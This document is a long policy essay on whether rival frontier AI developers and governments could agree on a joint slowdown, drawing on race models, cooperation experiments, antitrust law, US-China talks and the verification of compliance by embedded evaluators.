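Teams take more risks when they know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a close second cuts them to stay ahead. Openness between developers therefore does not necessarily improve safety.

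However, the model leaves out most of what a joint slowdown would involve. Each team chooses its precautions once, no team can pause or respond to a rival, and the race ends when the first AI is built. The three researchers themselves listed some of the model's simplifications, including the assumptions that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that capabilities are known exactly. The model is more useful for explaining why competing developers would skimp on safety than for judging whether they could agree to slow down.

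### Models in which developers can respond

Amodei's September essay prompted two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, to ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model two firms can speed up, pause and resume at any time. What society can safely handle improves at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can advance. While the leading firm is beyond that safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on how large the risk is:

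- **Low risk:** both firms earn more by racing than by keeping to the safe pace, so they race. Society might object, but neither firm would.
- **Middling risk:** both prefer the safe pace, but racing and pacing are each stable once they have started. This is an assurance game in which the players can watch each other.
- **High risk:** a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never stops, so permanent racing by both is not stable.

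In the middle case, a firm cannot bring about a joint slowdown just by going first. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a narrow lead slows down while its rival is determined to race. The firm is safe for a while, but it loses its lead, then has to race anyway, and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. So a developer can refuse to slow down alone even when slowing down would leave it only slightly worse off.

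Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. When risk is moderate and the rival's reaction is delayed long enough, this is worthwhile even though both firms would prefer to pace together. Hidden progress can turn an assurance game into one much like a prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. A firm has less reason to speed up if it knows its rival would notice and speed up too. Real developers can also respond, which favours openness, but they may still cut corners when they learn that a rival is close. It would help if outside evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed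 pace without revealing to rivals how capable its models were.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the safe level rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. In practice a developer can use a pause to do safety work, as Anthropic says it is doing, which makes pausing more valuable than it is in their model. The model also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to people outside the two firms, and they say a firm that cared about that harm would find pacing easier.

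Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing speeds up the move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve the three labs jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If the labs could still race but had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, the chance would be 54 per cent. By this reckoning, the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

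Each lab in the model races because it might win the commercial prize and because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan finds that the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule that sets a slower pace for every lab, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. (The split depends on which of the two reasons one removes first, and these figures average both orders.) When one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down part of the way, so this helps, but much less than a rule for everyone.

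These figures are illustrations, and Gan doesn't claim otherwise. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how large the gap between racing and coordination could be if the scenario is about right, but it can't show that developers are racing too fast.

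### People who cooperate if others do

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people cooperate on condition that others do. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 Zurich undergraduates into groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens, which they could keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it earned 1.6 for the group but returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

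If all four students gave everything, each would end up with 32 tokens, against 20 if nobody gave. But a student who kept everything while the other three gave everything would get 44, and a student who gave everything and was the only one to give anything would get 8. For players who care only about their own money, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and they never contribute.

Each student filled in a table saying how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The experimenters paid one randomly chosen member of each group according to the table, so careless answers could cost real money. The students played only once and anonymously, which means that nobody was building a reputation. Their answers fell into these groups:

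| Type | Number of students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more when others give more | 22 | 50% |
| Never gives anything | 13 | 30% |
| Matches others up to about half, then gives less | 6 | 14% |
| Other patterns | 3 | 7% |

Half the students, then, turned down extra money to cooperate when others did. In money terms, they faced a prisoner's dilemma, but their preferences made it closer to an assurance game. The same could be true of a developer. Showing that a company would earn more by racing while others slowed does not show that its leaders would prefer to race.

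Only four of the 44, though, matched the others exactly at every level, and most of the remaining willing cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues called this conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias".

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, showed how much the bias harms cooperation. They had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds in groups that changed every time. This time 55 per cent were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent never gave anything. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in every session.

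When the researchers simulated groups made up entirely of average conditional cooperators, contributions fell even without free riders. On average, a student gave about 1 token plus 0.43 for each token they expected from the others. If everyone behaves like this and expects each round to repeat the last, contributions drop from 8 to 4.4 and then to 2.8. Contributions fell more slowly in real groups because people were slow to revise their expectations. Simulated players who fully matched one another's contributions kept cooperating at the original level.

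A slowdown could unravel in the same way without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, and each developer in turn delays its own for three quarters as long as the last delay. After four such steps, the delay is under two weeks, yet each company could truthfully say that it had responded to its rivals' restraint. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation needs other support, such as communication, punishment, rewards or well-designed institutions.

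We can't infer from students playing for about $20 what share of chief executives would match a rival's slowdown. A chief executive also answers to a board and investors, who may not share the executive's preferences, and the temptation to pull ahead is far larger at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But companies are in some ways better placed to cooperate than the students were. There are only a few of them, they know one another, they compete in the same market year after year, and they can talk, within the limits of competition law.

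Inequality among developers is a reason to expect less cooperation from them than from the students. Every student had the same number of tokens and the same return, whereas developers differ in their leads, their finances and how dangerous they think AI is. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite several experiments in which groups reached the best joint outcome less often when members valued it differently. The student experiments are most useful for revealing a mechanism that doesn't depend on the players being students. Cooperation among people who sincerely want it can decay because each does slightly less than the others.

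### What a leader can afford

A leader that delays by less than its lead keeps its place, so the value of 0 that the assurance game gives to slowing alone is too low for it. Suppose a short delay alone is worth 1.8 to the leader, compared with 2 for a joint race. With a single rival, the leader then needs only a 1/6 chance that the rival will join. With four independent rivals who must all join, each needs to be about 64 per cent likely to do so. If the delay also benefited the leader directly, for example by making its model harder to steal, slowing alone might be worth more than 2, in which case the leader would slow whatever its rivals did.

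This could explain how a developer can sincerely say that it can't slow down alone and then delay a model by six weeks, since a short delay and a long slowdown have different payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a margin doesn't make a developer slow down. If racing while others slow is worth 5 to the developer and slowing with them is worth 4, it will race no matter how little it would lose by slowing alone.

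*Racing to the Precipice* finds that, in its model, when all capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a limit of 1. If the leader is more careful than that, the second-place team does better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 allows 0.6. Lower enmity allows more safety for the same lead. Askell and colleagues likewise note that in a race without a finish line, a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

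Each delay uses up some of a developer's lead, though. Two six-week delays would use up almost all of a three-month lead, and after that the developer would need as much confidence as anyone else that its rivals would slow down too. It also has to know that it is ahead, which is hard when rivals keep their best models to themselves. And if several companies follow Scott Alexander's plan C, which is to build up a lead so that they can be careful later, they all race and none of them gets the lead it wanted.

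Developers behind the leader have no lead to give up, and it may not be their turn to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing outcome, the leader waits at the safe level while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep to the safe pace. A follower that races while calling for a joint slowdown could therefore be doing its part. But when leads are only a few months and most of the evidence is private, several developers can each believe they are the follower, and each will keep racing while it waits for another to pause.

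## Can the condition be met, given rival companies, Washington and Beijing?

A developer that will slow down only if everyone does may be waiting for something that can't happen. The September and November offers depend on enough companies joining and on competition law allowing them to agree on a pace. They also depend on Washington helping, or at least not interfering, and on China slowing down too or staying behind.

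### Four of the five American developers

The condition is easiest to meet among the companies. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies had already been discussing safety for several weeks when Amodei published his September essay, and that they were working on an industry standards body. Within 48 hours of the essay's publication, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it, so the leaders of four of the five American frontier developers were on record in favour of some kind of pacing.

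Meta was the exception, as Zuckerberg responded without endorsing the proposal. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he compared the choice to carmaking, arguing that giving up on building better cars has nothing to do with refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. He might therefore hold back a dangerous model, but he has not agreed to improve models more slowly, so a purely voluntary slowdown has already failed if "everyone" includes Meta.

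The other companies could slow down without Meta or ask the government to make it slow down too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up, which would make Meta's consent less important. But a slowdown makes catching up easier, and Google's recent releases suggest that the leading group is larger than two. Amodei prefers a legal requirement for everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes his argument that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". On that view, Meta's refusal shows why a law is necessary, and is only weak evidence about whether a slowdown is possible.

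### How much delay a lead can buy

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that without China, democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese projects. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. GLM-5.3 took about eight months to nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws, a gap within that range.

If the Americans would normally improve as fast as their Chinese rivals, the most they can delay in total before losing their lead is the length of that lead, however they spread the delay out. Suppose they are six months ahead. If they stop completely, the Chinese draw level after six months. If they carry on at half speed, the Chinese need 12 months, and at three-quarters speed 24 months, but in each case the Americans have put off only six months of progress.

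Amodei wanted an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. A lead of six to 12 months gives American companies one extra year at best, and only if they use up the whole lead. A second year requires China to slow down too or be held back.

Amodei would use export controls on chips to hold China back. If a chip shortage cut the Chinese pace by a quarter while the Americans halved theirs, a six-month American lead would last 24 months and allow 12 months of delay, rather than the six months possible if China did not slow. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* finds that controls on chips and chip-making equipment have slowed China's efforts to catch up, but argues that they are "only postponing the inevitable". It cites R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which beat several leading American models with a fraction of the computing power.

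The same calculation applies within the United States, but with smaller gaps. If Meta were three months behind, the other four developers could put off only three months of progress before Meta caught up. Meta could therefore undermine a voluntary slowdown sooner than China could.

These sums are too simple because they treat each developer's progress as independent. A company can train its models on the output of a rival's better ones, a technique called distillation. A follower that depends on distillation will slow down when the leader does, because it has less to copy, and it cannot overtake the leader by copying alone. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also help followers catch up. Once a developer publishes one, any company can start from that level, and no agreement among developers can take it back. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI ecosystem is more open-source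 than America's.

The length of the lead is also in dispute. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher and writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Bauschard asks what the lead is in, since the United States might have the best model at mathematics while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals. He wants to know whether a given advantage would let one side do something to the other that it couldn't do before. This matters for a slowdown because a country that measures its lead by test scores might refuse a delay that wouldn't weaken it militarily.

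### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of a restriction if it is part of a genuine collaboration, but treat a simple agreement among competitors to produce less as illegal without examining its effects. Even a compelling safety reason is unlikely to make such an agreement legal. Courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly as an agreement of this kind.

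The wording of an agreement therefore affects its legal risk. Holland & Knight distinguishes between a joint promise to slow capabilities and a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by what they said. He said they could have emphasised shared safety protocols and let slower releases follow. The table ranks possible arrangements roughly by legal risk.

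| Arrangement | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company admits outside evaluators by its own decision | Little | Competitors agree on nothing |
| Companies warn each other of attacks and software flaws | Low | US agencies accepted similar sharing in 2014 |
| Companies research safety together but set their own timetables | Lower | Courts would probably weigh benefits against harms |
| A model with a named dangerous ability must pass agreed tests before work on it continues | Uncertain | A safety standard that also delays products |
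| Companies cap training computing power or the pace of improvement | High | Resembles an agreement to produce less |
| Companies agree not to be safer than a set minimum | High | Keeps quality down |

The last row comes from the car industry. According to Clubic, several manufacturers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI companies that agree on a common safety standard need to leave each other free to exceed it.

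David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less worried. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and competition, and that the law already protects it. But companies have little official guidance on the question. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that in December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and that the antitrust agencies had not replaced them by the summer of 2026.

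Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Such conversations carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement to limit the rate of progress. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That request goes well beyond a narrow waiver, but it is closer to what Amodei's second step would need.

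Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and his lobbyist Chris Lehane said the three companies could discuss safety without one. They and Amodei could both be right, because in Altman's version of pacing the companies never agree on a pace. That makes his version legally easier, but it leaves out the agreement that would reassure each company that its rivals will slow down too.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought both would protect established firms from newcomers. Officials were more open to specific proposals. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to anyone from a frontier lab with a concern, and the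 department has a procedure for reviewing planned collaborations. But the article warns that the 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information does not settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates.

Even with a favourable opinion from the department, a company could still face private lawsuits, which Holland & Knight lists among the risks. A statute could remove that risk, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance in Washington to creating one. The companies would not need to agree on a pace if the government set it.

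### What Washington has refused and what it has done

President Trump rejected the idea within three days of Amodei's essay. He called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". A government that thinks the winner takes everything has little reason to value a joint slowdown, even if the other side is trustworthy. According to Alberto, Altman suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead.

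The US government has the power to make American AI companies slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it could require them to pace development today, with little setup time. The simplest of the paper's four options is a compulsory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Those were limits on products, and limits on training would be harder to police, but they make it difficult for the administration to claim that it can't slow companies down.

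On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press reported that the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

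The accord is the only arrangement that all five American frontier developers have joined, and it contains no terms on the pace of development. Meta's signature suggests that Zuckerberg objects more to collective limits on pace than to outside scrutiny. But Meta may have signed only because a company finds it hard to refuse an invitation from the president when the promises are unenforceable.

By December the politics had shifted more than the law. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January after winning the midterm elections. But Amodei called the limits on self-improvement he published on 30 November an early outline of possible legislation. Even if Congress passed a bill based on them, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Narrower bills have got further. ChinaTalk describes one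 from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require the government to act on the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. A narrower version is before the House.

### What Beijing has said

Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's essay. The *Global Times*, as Alberto quotes it, saw an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude it from the governance of AI. The newspaper's criticism doesn't commit the Chinese government to a position. The complaint is also about China's place in the arrangement, so Beijing could still agree to a slowdown on terms more favourable to China.

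Two weeks later, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' accounts of the agreement, neither of which mentions slowing anything down. The accounts differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording".

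Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to carry useful warnings, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely incident would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

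In November, Bessent said that the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He spoke of preventing misunderstandings but did not mention limits.

Experts disagree about whether the US and China should discuss limits on AI development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it accepted that the talks would not produce a treaty soon. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called it a mistake to treat the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. It was responding to McGuire, who wanted an agreement with some constraints on China's AI development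 and "modest constraints" on America's.

Chinese developers showed no sign of slowing down in September. ModelTalk describes Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and its competitor Moonshot as "turning the crank". In the pacing outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a follower keeps going until it reaches the safe level, so the Chinese companies' current pace doesn't show that they would refuse to slow down later. But it does mean American companies can't expect a signal from them soon.

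### Amodei's ladder

Amodei ranks international agreements by difficulty, and the easiest is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He had hoped that Trump and Xi would agree to such a ban in September, according to an interview quoted in *Silly (2026)*, a hostile blog post. The AI terms that the two governments announced don't include one.

| Agreement | What each side gives up | Progress by December 2026 | Main difficulty |
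|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses, such as biological weapons | Almost nothing it admits to wanting | No ban; DNA-screening bills in Congress | Both countries must enforce it at home |
| Testing models before release | Some secrecy and time | Talk of exchanging testing methods | Agreeing on the tests |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Some speed | None | Nobody can see the speed from outside |
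| Full pacing, or a "pause" | Most of the gains from racing | None between governments | Military incentives and distrust |

The lower steps are easier but do less to slow the race. A ban on AI-designed pathogens would reduce one danger without delaying any frontier model. It would still require cooperation from China, which ChinaTalk says has about 34 per cent of the world's providers of synthetic DNA, so American screening alone would miss many orders. ChinaTalk also says the Trump administration dropped the previous screening framework and has yet to produce the stronger replacement it promised. That leaves the United States poorly placed to demand that China do its part in even the easiest agreement.

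The jump from the second step to the third is the largest. The New Indian Express objects to Amodei's comparison of a speed limit with missile treaties, arguing that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where it is answering questions about recipes. It cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. If governments follow that precedent, they will first limit what they can already observe, such as released models. Amodei also called a joint speed limit "very difficult", though he blamed the military incentives.

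Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the top step, a full stop, in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, while letting people keep the AI they already use. Their proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The plan shows that a full stop can be specified, but no government has offered to negotiate one.

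### Asking for a deal while keeping the lead

Amodei wants the United States to pursue an agreement with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls protect the American lead if talks fail, and a longer lead lets American companies delay for longer without Chinese consent. But if the controls stay whatever China does, China gets no chips in return for slowing down, and its only gain would be a safer race in which it remains behind.

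Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They would have the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. The same controls are useful as leverage because the United States could relax them, but doing so would end their usefulness for protecting a lead.

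The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, Amodei assumes this outcome in his essay and tries to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and chip controls do not have that effect. If so, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing could do more than Amodei suggests in his essay, which gives the idea one sentence.

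That conclusion is too strong to guide policy. A laggard without enough chips can't advance very fast, whatever it believes, and calculations of the American lead show that slowing China even modestly could double the delay available to American companies. Chip controls therefore provide time that the evidence might make China want to use.

The controls also affect how China interprets an American offer to slow down. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers think America seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. To them, such an offer suggests that China is about to catch up, which is a reason to speed up. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could also be dangerous, because Beijing might act, perhaps against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent.

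Hostile language adds to the difficulty. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it authoritarian and a "grave danger". He cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the export controls but agrees that hostile framing doesn't help. The wording probably matters less than the export controls on chips, since governments do negotiate with states they have denounced, and Trump and Xi reached their agreement within two weeks of Amodei's essay.

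### Can saying "it's impossible" make it so?

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Mowshowitz objects that in the same essay Amodei says flatly that others will go ahead regardless, which critics can call self-fulfilling too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more generally that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes companies' incentives.

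The charge is correct under some conditions. In the assurance game with one rival, a developer slows down only if it thinks the rival is at least two thirds likely to slow. If OpenAI puts the chance that Anthropic will slow at 70 per cent, it slows. If Amodei then says that coordination won't work and OpenAI lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it races, and his prediction comes true. But if OpenAI had started at 30 per cent, it would have raced anyway, so pessimism does the most damage when an agreement is close.

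Doubt that an agreement is possible can also slowly prevent one. Governments won't pay for ways of checking an agreement they consider impossible, and there can be no agreement without those checks. This is a good reason to take the employees' request for pacing tools seriously, even if a deal looks unlikely now.

Events in 2026 give the charge some support. In January Amodei said at Davos that he couldn't slow down. In September he called for a slowdown, and three rivals endorsed the idea within two days, which suggests that at least some of them had been waiting for someone to go first. But the Hugging Face incident may instead have changed everyone's mind at once. Endorsing the idea also required little of the rivals, so it proves only that they were willing to express support.

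"Others won't slow down" can be a forecast, an excuse or a bargaining position. Someone making a forecast should be able to say what would change it, and should revise it when that happens. Someone making an excuse will find another obstacle when the first is removed, and will carry on as before. Someone bargaining will drop the claim once the other side offers enough.

Amodei's statements about China are partly a forecast, partly a bargaining demand and possibly an excuse. He has loosened his condition since January, as a forecaster would. But at Davos he also asked for a ban on chip sales to China as a condition for slowing down. If Washington imposed the ban and Anthropic still didn't offer a longer delay, the Davos remark would look like an excuse. His claim that a full pause is "infeasible" can't be his main reason for rejecting one, since he also calls it undesirable.

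The competition-law obstacle is easier to test, because Woodward has already offered to meet the companies. A developer that sincerely sees the law as an obstacle could draft a specific agreement, such as a 60-day wait before any signatory uses a new frontier model to build the next, and ask the Justice Department to review it. An objection from the department would show that the obstacle was real. If the department didn't object and the developer still didn't sign, the developer would need another explanation for not signing.

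Governments are harder to test, since each can wait for the other to make an offer. Two weeks before he met Xi, Trump refused to slow down. He may have been bargaining, or he may believe that the winner takes everything. If China offered limits that American inspectors could check, his response would help show which is true, because a bargainer would at least discuss the offer. Similarly, an American offer to relax some chip controls in exchange for a slower pace on both sides could test Beijing's complaint about exclusion. Neither government has made such an offer in public.

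## How could a conditional promise be checked and made binding?

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware wrote that this was "obviously not going to happen", and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Whether they are right depends partly on whether anyone can verify a rival's restraint and on what a rival loses by breaking its word.

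### What a rival would need to see

If a developer promises to hold back large training runs, an inspector mainly needs to know how many chips it has and how long they have been running. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take all of them about 29 days. By counting the chips, an inspector can tell that the company could not have finished such a run in a week. The inspector cannot tell whether the company finished one in two months, because it could have used the chips to answer customers' questions during that time.

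A promise to limit computing power is easier to check than a promise to limit progress, but it may restrict the wrong thing. METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside this autumn, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration, so inspectors who only counted chips would have missed it.

The use of new models in research is the hardest of the three to observe, because employees and agents run the jobs on the company's own machines. Outsiders can't reliably infer it from released models either. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times the old pace, and METR's figure rose to about 1.9 once it included models that Anthropic had not released.

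| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and chip sales | Where large data centres are and roughly how much computing they could do | What the chips are doing |
| Monitoring devices in or beside the chips | Whether a cluster is running a large training job | Small experiments and better algorithms |
| Tests of released models | What a rival's products can do | Models the rival keeps to itself |
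| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, research logs and plans | Whatever the company withholds or the evaluators have no time to read |
| Private interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and the purpose of a job | Projects that only a few loyal people know about |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to checking compliance. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A violator with an even chance of evading each of three independent checks would evade all three only one time in eight. But Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop the race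 to superintelligence altogether. It would require tracking chips and checking their use, and would ban research that made the treaty harder to verify. They accept that new ways of building AI could weaken the scheme.

American developers can check on one another without waiting for most of this technology. They can let in the same evaluators, and their employees can talk to those evaluators without being accused of spying for a foreign power. For the risk report described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI, the fifth American frontier developer, did not take part.

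### What Anthropic let its evaluators see

METR did two pieces of work at Anthropic this autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That study began a month before Amodei promised embedded evaluators, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said it was separate from that promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced the second piece of work, for which the company had started to give an embedded METR team employee-like access.

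Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

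The exclusion of architecture matters most for a slowdown, because a developer could be making its fastest progress there. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architecture after an internal review when the stakes justify it. METR's other researchers cannot see the embedded team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could also make it harder for one evaluator to compare what two rivals are doing, which is necessary for checking a conditional promise.

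Some evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, though it wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that the two firms have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Having that much at stake in the relationship makes Accenture a poor choice to certify that Anthropic has kept a promise.

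Altman had said OpenAI would match the commitment, but by mid-October the company had not presented a plan. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies had also sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Mowshowitz complains that the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", though he does not accuse the companies of bad faith. Even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect, which he says makes full access expensive and annoying. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, raises a different problem in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but large banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades.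 Krell thinks the six evaluators will spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. He may be right about a general audit, but a team of six would be much better suited to a pledge that required them to answer one narrow question, such as who had used a certain model in the past fortnight.

### What METR found

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the earlier study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

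Most of the METR staff on the project shared the estimate of a doubled pace in October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That estimate depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

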